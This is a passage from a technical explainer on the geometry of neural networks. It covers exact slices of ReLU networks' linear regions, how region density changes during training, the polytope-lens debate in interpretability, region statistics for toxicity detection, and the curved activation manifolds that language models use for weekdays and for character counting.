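4. Compute the affine function that the first layer applies in each region, and use it to write the second layer's boundaries as lines there. Repeat steps 2 and 3 inside every region, and continue to the last layer.

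The same calculation, applied to the difference between two scores, gives the decision boundary.

On the square from −1 to 1, the three lines of the seven-region network cross each other at three points and the square's sides at six. Together with the square's corners, these points form a graph with 13 points and 19 edges. The search starts with the outer edge from (0, 1) to (0.5, 1). The shortest path back goes through (0, 0.5), so the first loop is a triangle, in which all three neurons are on. Following the triangle's slanted edge in the opposite direction gives the five-sided region below, where h1 is off. The search ends after seven loops.

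SyReNN computes the same kind of slice by cutting polygons one neuron at a time. SplineCam works with lines in the slice, and n lines have at most n(n − 1)/2 crossings, however many inputs the network has. For a random network with one layer of 1,000 neurons and 8,002 inputs, it found 132,569 regions in 134 seconds. Deep networks take longer, and SplineCam needed about seven minutes to find 1,000 regions on VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Humayun and colleagues also simplified the VGG networks by replacing their max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest of several neighbouring values, so the slices are exact for the modified networks.

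### Slicing a solid shape

A plane is much more informative when the network has only three inputs. Humayun and colleagues trained a network to represent the Stanford Bunny, a standard test shape in computer graphics. The network takes the coordinates of a point in space and returns that point's distance to the bunny's surface, with opposite signs inside and outside. The surface is the set of points where the output is zero, and a plane through the input space shows a cross-section of the bunny.

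They sliced this network, which has width 256 and depth 6, along the planes x = 0, y = 0 and z = 0. In each slice, many neurons from the deeper layers switch close to the bunny's outline, although only the final output defines that outline. The network's bends are evidently located where they are needed to represent the shape.

Every point in these slices is a meaningful input, and moving the plane through the bunny in small steps would reveal any detail thicker than one step. This is infeasible for digit images, which have 784 dimensions. A plane spans only two of them, and trying just ten positions along each of the other 782 would take 10⁷⁸² planes.

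### What slices have shown about training

Slices of classifiers are still useful for comparing networks on the same plane. On one MNIST plane, a convolutional network had 8,814 regions, while a fully connected network with slightly more parameters had 318. The convolutional network had more because it applies the same weights at many positions in an image, so each set of weights cuts the plane many times.

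In *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang and Wu (2020) compared batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's sums during training, with dropout, which switches off random neurons. In slices of small digit classifiers, both techniques produced many more regions than plain training. The regions were fairly even in size with batch normalisation, while dropout caused region boundaries to cluster near the decision boundary.

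Zhang and Wu then studied single regions of larger classifiers, with three layers of 1,024 neurons, in all 784 dimensions. Each region is defined by 4,640 inequalities, one for each neuron and two for each pixel's valid range. For each of the ten labels, they searched the region for inputs that the network would give that label. The table shows how many labels occur in the region around a test image, averaged over 1,000 images. The learning rate sets the size of each training step.

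| Training | Accuracy, higher learning rate | Labels per region | Accuracy, lower learning rate | Labels per region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 97.8% | 1.1 | 98.0% | 8.8 |
| Batch normalisation | 97.9% | 1.1 | 98.3% | 2.6 |
| Dropout | 97.5% | 1.0 | 98.2% | 1.0 |

All six networks are about equally accurate, but their regions differ greatly. In the plain network with the lower learning rate, the region around a typical test image contains inputs with almost every label. The results also depend on the task. In convolutional networks for colour photographs, batch normalisation raised the number of labels per region from 7.8 to 10.0, while dropout lowered it to 2.9.

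Zhang and Wu acknowledge that one slice "may not be convincing enough" to describe a whole input space. They therefore repeated the comparison on the task of separating two spirals and found the same patterns. That task has only two input dimensions, so the plane is the whole input space.

Researchers have also used slices to study networks that learn without labels, for example by learning to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same image. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026) used SplineCam to count the linear regions on a plane through images of a zero, a one and a two. Training without labels didn't consistently produce fewer regions. At an accuracy of just under 84%, a method with labels produced about 7,200 regions and a method without labels produced 4,297. However, another method without labels produced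 8,731 regions at an accuracy of only 66%, more than the 7,365 from a method with labels that reached 85%. The tables give a single count for each method, so it's unclear how much the counts would change on another plane.

Their most practical result is an earlier sign of collapse, a failure in which a network gives nearly the same output for every image. They caused collapse deliberately by removing a component that prevents it. By about step 150 of training, the plane had only 5% of its original regions. The spread of the network's outputs, which is the usual warning sign, began to shrink steadily only around step 400.

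### Region density near the training images

The number of regions near the data can rise and fall during training. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) trained a network with four layers of 200 neurons on 1,000 MNIST images for 100,000 steps. The density of region boundaries around the images first fell, then rose while the network was learning to fit them, and fell again after about 10,000 steps. At about the same time as this second fall, the network began to correctly classify adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool it. It had learned to classify ordinary test images much earlier.

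The method estimates these densities by sampling points around an image, typically 50 points at a distance of 0.005 in 25 random perpendicular directions and their opposites. It then counts the neurons whose sums are positive at some of these points and negative at others. In later layers, it treats the 50 points as the corners of the neighbourhood, which is only approximately right because earlier layers may have bent the neighbourhood.

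SplineCam's exact slices, taken on planes through three training images, showed that the region boundaries had gathered along the decision boundary, leaving larger regions around the images. The density of region boundaries also fell around random points, so they hadn't simply spread into the space between the images.

Despite the paper's title, this doesn't always happen. A convolutional network with batch normalisation didn't develop the late resistance to adversarial examples, and in a larger network trained on the ImageNet photographs the density kept rising. Humayun and colleagues don't know why the boundaries first gather near the data and later move away.

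Earlier studies found other patterns. Hanin and Rolnick reported in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) that the total size of the region boundaries stayed roughly constant while a network learned MNIST. In the SplineCam experiments on CIFAR-10, the regions around images shrank over 100 passes through the training data. Those runs may have ended before the late fall began.

Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, found the same late drop on 1,000 MNIST images with a different measure. They add random noise to the neurons' biases and calculate the average amount of boundary per unit of volume near the data. They prove that a low boundary density limits the network's average slope there, and small slopes make it harder for a slight change to an image to alter its label. But the limit also depends on how strongly later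 layers amplify changes, which varies during training, so they caution that their theorem may not fully explain the link.

The most carefully controlled evidence comes from Özkan and Hirsch, who counted neuron switches along lines between breast cancer records rather than on planes through images. They trained five networks on each of ten splits of the data, kept the lines fixed during training, and added a control group of lines between random points. The table shows how much the number of switches changed, averaged over the 50 runs.

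| Line between | Two hidden layers | Three hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Two malignant cases | −24.1% | −27.3% |
| Two benign cases | −22.5% | −25.9% |
| A malignant and a benign case | +18.6% | +15.5% |
| Two random points | −4.3% | −9.2% |

The first three changes had the same direction in every run and were larger in deeper layers. Between malignant cases, the number of switches fell by 7.7% in the first of three layers and by 48.5% in the third. This fits the idea that boundaries move from the data towards the decision boundary, but the study covers only one dataset with 30 features.

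### What a plane can prove

An exact slice proves how the network behaves on that plane. If a polygon contains no decision boundary, every mixture in it gets the same label. A wrong label on the plane is also a real mistake if the mixture is an image the network ought to recognise. Humayun and colleagues produced images from the boundary between the digits 2 and 3, and some clearly look like a 3, so the boundary is probably in the wrong place there.

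The distance to the decision boundary is much easier to misread. Suppose a digit has a margin of 1, and the margin falls by 0.1 for every unit by which we raise any pixel. If dᵢ is the change in pixel i, then

margin = 1 − 0.1(d₁ + d₂ + … + d₇₈₄).

On a plane where only the first two pixels change, by d₁ and d₂, the boundary is the line d₁ + d₂ = 10. Its nearest point is (5, 5), at a distance of about 7.1. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, so no valid image on this plane reaches the boundary. The classifier looks safe on the plane even though raising all 784 pixels by just 0.013 crosses the boundary. The true distance to the boundary is 10/√784, or about 0.36, which is about a twentieth of the distance on the plane.

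This plane is typical. The distance to the boundary within a plane depends only on the part of the margin's slope that lies in that plane. For a random plane in n dimensions, that part is usually about √(2/n) of the full slope, so a flat boundary looks about √(n/2) times as far away as it is. The factor is 20 for an MNIST digit and about 270 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

A plane through images with different labels has to cross the decision boundary, but the boundary point nearest to an image may lie off the plane. Zhang and Wu found that the regions where adversarial examples cross the boundary differ in size from the regions crossed on the way to an average image of another digit. Studying the crossings between ordinary images may therefore reveal little about the crossings an attacker would use.

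The distance from an image to the decision boundary, measured within a plane, is an upper limit on the true distance. A plane can therefore prove that a classifier is fragile, but not that it is robust. In one SplineCam example, the decision boundary of a classifier learning to tell tabby cats from Egyptian cats moved out of the plotted region between epochs 100 and 150. It may have moved away from the photographs, or it may have moved closer to them in one of the thousands of directions outside the plane.

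Humayun and colleagues also tested whether one plane is enough to measure region density. They drew 20 randomly oriented squares around each of five photographs. The average region size varied 13 to 30 times less between squares than individual region sizes varied within a square, so they suggest that one plane may be enough. However, averages vary less than individual values, and if the regions were independent, the average of 1,000 of them would vary about 32 times less. A better test would compare the variation between squares with the differences between the networks under study. Even a reliable average density wouldn't show how close the decision boundary is.

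### Curves that join trained networks

Planes have misled researchers in another high-dimensional space, where each point is a complete set of a network's weights. Each point has a loss, the error that training tries to reduce. Two networks trained from different random starting weights both reach low loss, but the loss is usually high on the straight line between them. *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues, 2018) reports that the test error of a VGG16 network rose to 90% halfway along such a line, no better than guessing among ten labels. On a plane through three trained networks, each appeared to sit in its own valley of low loss.

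A simple landscape with three weights shows how this picture can mislead:

loss = (x² + y² − 1)² + z².

The points (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0) both have zero loss. On the plane y = 0, they are the only such points, and the loss rises to 1 along the straight line between them. On the plane z = 0, they lie on a circle of zero loss. Both slices are exact, but only the second contains a zero-loss path between the points.

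Garipov and colleagues searched for low-loss paths between trained networks. They joined two networks by a path with a single bend, then repeatedly picked a random point on the path and moved the bend to reduce the loss there. The loss was almost constant along the resulting path. On the plane through the two networks and the bend, the low-loss valleys around the two networks are connected.

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) independently found similar paths in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, using a method from chemistry. They placed a chain of networks between two trained ones, lowered each one's loss by moving it at right angles to the chain, and added more networks wherever the loss was still high. Along the paths, the training loss stayed nearly constant and the test error rose only slightly. The networks at the ends classified images differently,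 since any two of the more advanced ones shared at most 70% of their misclassified images.

*Loss Patterns of Neural Networks* (2019) extends the search from curves to surfaces, which it fits to an arbitrary constraint. It also cites a proof by Nguyen that, under mild assumptions, the weights with a loss below any given level form a connected set. Because there are so many surfaces to choose from, a striking picture may reflect the search that produced it more than the loss landscape as a whole.

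### Choosing and reporting planes

The same problem arises with images, so the choice of plane should be part of the experiment's design. Some precautions cost very little:

- Choose the images by a rule set in advance, such as drawing one at random from each of three classes, and keep every plane that the rule produces.
- Use the same planes for every network and every stage of training, as Özkan and Hirsch did with their lines.
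- Repeat the measurement on many planes and with several training runs, and report how much the results vary.
- Include planes through random points, to separate changes near the data from changes everywhere.
- State how large the picture is in units of distance between images, mark the triangle between the three images, and show where pixel values become invalid.

Robustness studies should also include planes through an image and an adversarial example made from it, because the boundary is known to be close to the image in at least one direction in those planes. If a search finds no adversarial example, only a verifier that covers all 784 dimensions can prove that none exists within a given distance of the image.

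## Linear regions as units of explanation in large models

In a small network that chooses between actions, the inequalities around one input can explain one decision. A large language model has far too many regions for this, and almost every word it processes falls in a different one. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, therefore proposed explaining large models through groups of neighbouring regions. (A polytope is a shape with flat faces, such as a linear region.)

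### Neurons with several meanings

Researchers often interpret a neuron by collecting the inputs that activate it most strongly. In many cases these inputs have nothing in common. Black and colleagues show a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both dog noses and metal poles. A neuron in the language model GPT2-Medium responds to commas in lists, adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and some prepositions.

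Another candidate for the unit of meaning is a direction in activation space, which combines many neurons in fixed proportions. But if a layer represents more features than it has neurons, the directions can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature partly activates others. ReLU can suppress this interference. Suppose neuron A responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and neuron B to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. If each has the value 1 when active, a later neuron that computes ReLU(A + B − 1) is on for a car wheel and off for any of the other objects alone. (A picture with a cat's ear and a dog's nose would still fool it.)

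ReLU also limits the range over which a direction keeps its meaning. Doubling the values in one layer of a purely linear network doubles the final scores and leaves the decision unchanged, but in a ReLU network it can switch later neurons on or off. When Black and colleagues scaled up the activations for a photograph of a cougar, InceptionV1 classified it as a cheetah. The point where a direction stops being reliable can't be inferred from the direction itself, but Black and colleagues hoped that the boundaries between regions would indicate it.

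### Grouping inputs by activation pattern

The activation pattern across one or more layers can be written as a string of ones and zeros. The strings for neighbouring regions differ in a single entry, so the network usually applies similar affine functions in both regions. The number of entries that differ between two inputs' strings is therefore a rough measure of how differently the network treats those inputs.

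They looked for groups with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters in data. They first clustered the activations. Most clusters had a single meaning, such as a particular kind of animal in InceptionV1, or DNA sequences and specific emotional states in the language model GPT2-small. They then clustered only the strings of ones and zeros from GPT2-small and still found meaningful groups. One cluster in an earlier layer contained "http" and "https", and one in a later layer contained phrases for groups of patients in medical trials. The strings leave out the size of every value, but each entry gives an inequality that the activations satisfy, so together the entries locate an input fairly precisely.

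This is weak evidence that regions are the right unit. Any network that treats nearby points similarly will have clusters with a shared meaning, and Black and colleagues expect any method that groups close enough activations to find them. A commenter on the work suggested the harder test of checking whether the values along one direction with several meanings fall into separate ranges, one for each meaning. Clustering a layer's full set of values doesn't test this.

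Black and colleagues also extracted 64 directions from one layer of GPT2-small with a standard method for splitting data into additive parts. Most of these directions had a single meaning, whereas they should have changed meaning as they passed through different regions if meaning depended strongly on the region.

### Boundaries between classes

If regions reflect meaning, a network should have more boundaries between images of different classes than between images of the same class. Images of different classes also tend to be further apart, so Black and colleagues divide the number of differing entries by the distance between the two images' activations.

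We can compute the same density in the seven-region network. The points (0.4, 0.3) and (−0.1, −0.1) get different actions. Their patterns differ in two entries and the points are 0.64 apart, so the density is about 3.1. The points (0.4, 0.3) and (1, 1) have the same action and pattern, so their density is zero. But the measure can only be right on average. The density is also zero between (1, 1) and (0.1, 0.1), which get different actions, because the decision boundary runs through the region they share.

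In InceptionV1, the density was lower between images of the same class than between images of different classes. The difference was small but far too consistent to be chance, and it grew towards the output. An untrained network did not have this pattern.

The attempt to find where a direction stops being reliable was less successful. Black and colleagues expected the predicted class to change where a scaled activation crosses many boundaries. Activations that were scaled down did cross a dense band of boundaries about halfway to the origin, and untrained networks again had no such band. But scaling activations up often changed the class where there were few boundaries. The example that motivated the search, in which the cougar became a cheetah, involved scaling up, so the boundaries don't explain it.

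### Random networks and geometric noise

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, objected that every ReLU network divides its inputs into such regions, even one with random weights. Their existence therefore explains nothing about what a network has learned. Nanda also argued that a network can have meaningful directions without being linear. A layer can use its nonlinearity to turn meaningful directions into new ones, and researchers can study how it does so.

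The team behind the proposal replied that meaningful directions and meaningful regions can coexist, and that regions matter only where a linear account fails. The experiments support part of each position. Random networks have regions too, but the difference in boundary density appears only after training, so the arrangement of the regions carries some information. The good results with directions suggest that a linear account often works. The clusters were not compared with those from an untrained network, so they don't answer the objection.

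A later dispute shows why such controls matter. A prominent 2025 paper reported that, in a language model's representations, categories of concepts form a different kind of polytope, with concepts at the corners. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues found the same geometry for random concepts.

Vaintrob argues in the LessWrong post *On polytopes* that the exact shapes of regions are mostly noise. If we approximate the curve y = sin(x) by joining random points on it with straight lines, the lengths of the pieces depend mainly on which points we chose. But averages over many pieces can be informative. A straight piece of width w misses the curve by at most w²/8 times the curve's largest second derivative there, so a good approximation needs shorter pieces where the curve bends more. Vaintrob concludes that the density of regions is a rough measure of curvature.

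Vaintrob also warns against relying on two-dimensional pictures. Even a layer that only applies ReLU to 768 numbers, the width of GPT2-small's layers, has 2⁷⁶⁸ regions, or more than 10²³¹.

In the digit classifiers that Humayun and colleagues studied, the boundaries between linear regions first gathered around the training images and later moved to the decision boundary. Curvature may explain this shift. Vaintrob compares it to small magnets glued to a trampoline, with a large magnet underneath. At first each small magnet makes its own dent or bump. Later the dents and bumps merge into plateaus, and the surface is strongly curved only at their edges.

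One commenter suggested also recording how much the slope changes at each boundary. In the seven-region network, the margin's slope changes by 2 where h2 switches and by about 1.4 where h1 switches, but counting regions gives both boundaries equal weight. Vaintrob agreed that this is closely related to curvature but saw no need for methods built specifically for piecewise linear functions. Another commenter thought that such methods might still be useful and that the post dismissed them too confidently.

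The evidence from InceptionV1 fits Vaintrob's view, since the only pattern that appeared after training was statistical, and none of the experiments there depended on the exact shape of a region. But the objection applies to explanations, not proofs. If an aircraft network gives dangerous advice in some small region, a proof has to account for that region even if training put it there by chance.

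### Why transformers have no exact regions

Language models are usually transformers, which represent each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers and update these lists layer by layer. Three of their operations aren't piecewise linear:

- **Attention** moves information between tokens. It computes softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V are all linear functions of the input, d is a fixed size, and softmax turns scores into weights that add up to 1. The weights depend on the input and then multiply V, which also depends on the input.
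- **Normalisation** divides a list by a measure of its overall size, so doubling the list leaves the result unchanged.
- **Smooth activation functions** have no sharp switch. Swish, for example, computes x × sigmoid(x), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). It returns 0.73 for 1 and 1.76 for 2.

Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar (2023), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation*, treat a smooth neuron as one that is on with some probability. For Swish, we can read sigmoid(x) as that probability, where x is the neuron's sum. It is 99% when x is 5 but 52% when x is 0.1, so the regions have blurred edges.

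The claim that the resulting formula is exact for language models goes too far. Llama models multiply the output of each smooth neuron, called a gate, by another linear function of the input. Even with ReLU gates, the product would be curved. For example, ReLU(x) × x is x² for positive x. The signs of the gates still divide the inputs into regions, but the layer isn't affine inside them.

Nanda was also concerned that normalisation would make it hard for a model to store meaning in regions, because rescaling an input could move it into a different region. The team replied that this isn't a problem if all boundaries pass through the origin. Each region is then a cone, and rescaling an input never moves it out of its cone. Balestriero and colleagues point out that this is true of the gates in current language models, because they have no biases. A cone is a set of directions, so in these layers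 the two candidate units, regions and directions, are much more alike than the debate suggests.

### Regions with a stable output

One can look for areas where the model's output barely changes, instead of asking which neurons are on. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the activations that two prompts produce after a model's first layer. They moved from one to the other in 50 equal steps and ran the rest of the model at each step.

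One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". The output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. For prompts with similar meanings, such as sentences ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a steady rate. Janiak and colleagues interpret this to mean that the dissimilar prompts lie in two stable regions and the similar prompts lie in one.

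Between dissimilar prompts, the output typically crossed one boundary while hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer changed sign. The gate count underestimates the number of region boundaries because it leaves out the other layers. Most of these boundaries evidently make little difference to the output by themselves, so a useful unit has to be much larger than a single region.

Janiak and colleagues tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts and found that, as activations moved from one prompt to the other, the output jumped more sharply in larger models and after more training. With random weights, the output changed almost steadily, so stable regions, unlike linear regions, are learned. However, the models had at most 7 billion parameters, and results were similar in several other model families but not in Gemma. The tests also didn't measure the size of the regions directly, and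 they used artificial activations between prompts that a model may never produce in normal use.

### Detecting toxic text

Balestriero and colleagues use statistics about regions to detect toxic text. They extract seven numbers from each layer of a language model. Four describe the share of gates that are positive: its average over the text, and its minimum, maximum and spread across tokens. The other three are the minimum, average and spread of the tokens' distances to the nearest region boundary. For a gate with weights w, the distance from an input x to the gate's boundary is |w·x| divided by the length of w.

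A model with 32 layers gives 224 numbers, which go into a simple classifier trained on labelled examples. The table shows the classifier's AUC, in per cent, for ranking toxic texts above harmless ones.

| Test | Llama2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed texts, all layers | 99.2 | 98.5 |
| Mixed texts, first three layers | 94.7 | 93.7 |
| Harmless texts include clean Wikipedia comments | 89.8 | 88.1 |

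The best existing toxicity classifier reached 82.1% on the mixed texts. Using only the first three layers, the new method takes about 5 milliseconds per text, so it could screen a prompt before the model has finished processing it.

The comparison gives the new method an advantage, though, because only its classifier was trained on the mixed texts. Several of the existing classifiers, including the best one, had learned from the same kind of Wikipedia comments that make up part of the mix. In a separate test, the features also distinguished sources such as computer code, patents and medical papers almost perfectly. Many of the toxic examples were Wikipedia comments, so part of the 99% may come from recognising the source. The lower scores in the last row are probably a better guide to how well the features detect toxicity itself.

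Vaintrob, who is unsure about the experiment, offers a different explanation, though it can't be the main one. Developers often train models on human ratings to discourage toxic answers, and this training may work partly by memorising cases. That would make the model's function curve more strongly around some inputs, which would show up in the region statistics. But the Mistral model in the test had no such training and scored almost as well as Llama2.

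Vaintrob also predicted that a single measure of curvature would provide much of the signal. The results on text sources support this to some extent, since each of the seven features alone was enough to identify the sources. The features can flag a text, but they don't show which words are toxic or what information the model has extracted about them.

### One linear map for one text

A different approach keeps the whole calculation but describes it at only one input. Golden, in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, writes every operation in a transformer as A(x)x, where A(x) is a matrix that depends on the input. For a particular text, Golden runs the model, records all these matrices and treats them as constants. The gates, attention weights and normalisation factors are then fixed, and the rest is linear. The final output y, from which the model predicts the next token,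 becomes

y = J₀x₀ + J₁x₁ + … + Jₖxₖ,

with one matrix J for each token x. On models with up to 14 billion parameters, this reproduced the output with a relative error below 10⁻¹³.

Such accuracy doesn't show that the matrices are a good explanation, because for any nonzero input and any output, some matrix turns the input into the output. These matrices are more interesting than an arbitrary choice because they come from the model's weights, with its gates and attention fixed at their values for that text.

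The matrices are large, but a few directions account for most of their effect. Golden translates these directions into words. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the input directions of Llama 3.2 3B included "bridge" and "Marin", and its output directions included "most" and "first", both plausible next words. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025), an earlier version, follows the same prompt through the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, which predicted "Golden". The early layers gave unintelligible words, later ones gave general terms for bridges, and then names from around San Francisco appeared.

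Golden also used a matrix from the phrase "The Golden Gate" to steer models on prompts about other topics. After "I'm going to arizona to see the", Llama produced a plan to hike the "Bright Golden Gate Bridge" in the Grand Canyon. These were pilot tests with a handful of prompts, but they suggest that the matrix contains information about the bridge that the model can use in other contexts.

The main limit is that the description holds only at the exact input. For Swish at x = 1, fixing the sigmoid at 0.73 gives the linear map 0.73x, which is exact at 1 but gives 1.46 at 2, where the true value is 1.76. Its slope is also wrong at 1, where Swish has a slope of 0.93. Golden's map therefore gives the output but can't predict the effect of a small change in the input, whereas the affine function of a region in a ReLU network gives both.

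Golden argues that this matters less for language, because real texts use a fixed set of tokens and never the points between them. But people usually want to know what would happen if the text were different, and changing a single word requires a new set of matrices. Fixing the attention weights also doesn't explain why the model attended to "bridge". Computing the matrices for eight tokens took about 10 seconds on Llama 3.2 3B, which is fast enough to study selected prompts but not to monitor a model in use.

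### Learning the regions from activations

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, give up exact regions and learn approximate ones from the activations that a model produces on real text. They describe each activation as

x = μ + Wz + noise,

where μ is the centre of a region, the columns of W are ten directions in which activations vary within it, and z contains the position along each of them. Each region is a Gaussian, a cloud of points that is densest at its centre. Clouds can overlap, so an activation belongs to each with some probability. For example, if two equally common clouds on a line have centres at 0 and 4 and a standard deviation of 1, the point 1 belongs to the first with a probability of 98%.

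Learned regions capture more than the clusters from GPT2-small, which put each input in one group and ignored differences within it. A commenter had asked how such groups could help describe a photograph of a duck on a sunny day, which requires combining "duck" with "sunny day". The centre of a learned region can represent a general topic, and its ten directions can represent variations on that topic. One region in Llama-3.1-8B covers films, and its directions separate genres. Another contains the word "National" in different contexts.

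Shafran and colleagues fitted up to 32,000 regions to 100 million activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They compared the regions with sparse autoencoders, a popular tool that describes each activation as a combination of a few directions from one long list. In most settings, moving an activation towards a region's centre steered the model's text better than using the autoencoder's directions, typically scoring about twice as high for coherence and relevance to the concept. The regions were also better at locating where a model stores particular information. On five of eight tasks they beat a strong method that learns from labelled examples, and they often came close to the best such method.

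These regions show where activations gather, not where the model's calculation changes. Two activations in the same region may still lead to different outputs, and the regions provide no formula that could be used in a proof. A concept can also span several regions. Emotions, for example, cover a group of neighbouring regions, so understanding how the model represents them requires working out how those regions fit together.

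## Curves and surfaces inside language models

The regions that Shafran and colleagues learned are clouds of activations, but some concepts have an order that a cloud doesn't capture. The days of the week repeat in a cycle, and the number of characters in a line of text goes up one at a time. In several language models, the activations for such concepts lie along a curve.

A curve in activation space is a pattern in the values that one layer produces when the model reads text. It is a one-dimensional manifold because a single number gives a point's position along it, however many dimensions the curve bends through. Researchers find such a curve by collecting the layer's values and fitting a shape to them, so the result depends on which texts they choose. By contrast, the weights of a ReLU network determine its linear regions exactly, for every possible input.

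The usual tool for finding such shapes is principal component analysis (PCA). It finds the direction in which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. If a few directions account for nearly all the variation, researchers can plot the activations along those directions and look for a shape.

### The weekday circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) reports circles for the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2-small and Mistral 7B. A circle suits calendar arithmetic because it turns addition into rotation. If Monday is at 0° and each later day is another 51.4° around, Saturday is at 257.1°. Adding three days means rotating another 154.3°, to 411.4°, which is a full turn plus 51.4°, or Tuesday.

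To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers then moved the activation for the named day to another day's position on the circle, and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer towards the new day almost as strongly as replacing the layer's whole activation, so the plane carries the information about which day the prompt named. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly, so having the circle isn't enough to do the arithmetic.

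A model may represent months on a circle and answer questions about them correctly without computing the answers by rotating around that circle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied part of the layer-18 activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying from a month question into an addition problem produced the ordinary sum, or the sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never a month. The copied activations also distinguished 9 from 21, which both correspond to September on a circle of twelve months.

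Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, which the model also uses for plain numbers, weekdays and hours. The circles these neurons work with repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, which suits decimal numbers. This is compatible with the earlier experiment, because moving the point on the weekday circle changes the starting day, however the model then adds.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters

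Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) describe a task where the model does seem to calculate with the curve itself. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which Anthropic first published in October 2025, they examine how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text wrapped at a fixed width. The model receives a list of tokens without their character counts.

Suppose lines can be at most 50 characters wide and the current one reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters. Adding a space and "aluminum" would make 51, so the line has to break before that word. If the line were about element 50 instead, adding a space and "tin" would make only 46, so the word would fit.

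Gurnee and colleagues rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the layer-2 activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages trace a twisting curve, and six directions capture 95% of the variation among them. In the first three directions, the curve looks like a corkscrew. A linear formula also predicts the count well, explaining 98.5% of its variation (R² = 0.985), even though the curve isn't straight, since a corkscrew also advances steadily along its axis.

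The model builds the curve with its attention heads. Five heads in the first layer each roughly estimate the character count from the number of tokens since the last line break, at about four characters per token, and correct for unusually long or short tokens. Each head's output lies almost on a straight line, and adding the outputs together produces the curve. These five heads together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads across the first two layers reach 0.97.

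### Why the curve ripples

The curve in six dimensions is a compromise between storing the 150 counts along a straight line and giving each count its own perpendicular direction. On a straight line, either neighbouring counts are too close together to tell apart or the activations for high counts become very large. Perpendicular directions would solve this but take up 150 dimensions.

Ideally, each count's vector would be similar to those of its neighbours and perpendicular to all the rest. Squeezing this arrangement into fewer dimensions makes it ripple. To see why, put the counts on a closed loop and keep only the best five dimensions. If each count was originally similar only to its very nearest neighbours, the cosine similarity of two counts separated by an angle θ on the loop becomes

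(1 + 2cos θ + 2cos 2θ) / 5.

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The formula gives 1 at 0°, 0 at 72°, −0.25 at 108°, 0 again at 144° and 0.2 at 180°. Because the similarity falls below zero and then rises again, the curve has to bend back and forth.

The vectors from Claude 3.5 Haiku have the same rippled pattern. A simulation of 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, in which each point attracted its closest neighbours and repelled the others, also produced it. Ripples are therefore a sign that an ordered quantity is packed into a small space, but they don't show that the model uses it.

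### Comparing the count with the line width

The model stores the width of earlier lines at the newline tokens, on a second curve. To compare the two curves, an attention head multiplies the current token's activation by one matrix and the newline's by another, then measures how well the results align. Gurnee and colleagues found "boundary heads" whose matrices rotate one curve relative to the other, so that each count aligns with a slightly larger width.

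For example, on a plain circle with 2° per character, a count of 42 is at 84° and a width of 50 is at 100°. A head that rotates the counts by 16° aligns the two exactly and gives the highest possible score, cos 0° = 1. It does the same for a count of 72 and a width of 80, so it detects that eight characters remain whatever the width. With 20 characters remaining, the two are 24° apart after the rotation and the score is still 0.91, so the signal is rather blurred. The rippled curve from the five-dimensional formula separates them better and lowers this score to 0.83.

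In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the cosine similarity between count and width vectors is at most about 0.25 before a boundary head's rotation and close to 1 after it. A randomly chosen head in the same layer produces almost no alignment. The model needs several boundary heads with different rotations because a single head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining.

Later layers represent the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit on the line from those that don't. When Gurnee and colleagues applied a boundary derived from averages to real text, it predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, so this simple geometry accounts for much but not all of the behaviour.

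### Interventions, illusions and a partial replication

To check that the model uses the count curve, Gurnee and colleagues deleted the directions that contain it and compared the effect with deleting the same number of random directions. Deleting the curve's directions did much more damage, but only where the next token was a line break. They also changed the count at the end of the "aluminum" line. They subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another count c:

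new activation = old activation − μ₄₂ + μ_c.

Making this change in only the six dimensions altered whether the model broke the line. This is strong evidence that the model uses the curve, since general damage wouldn't have such a specific effect.

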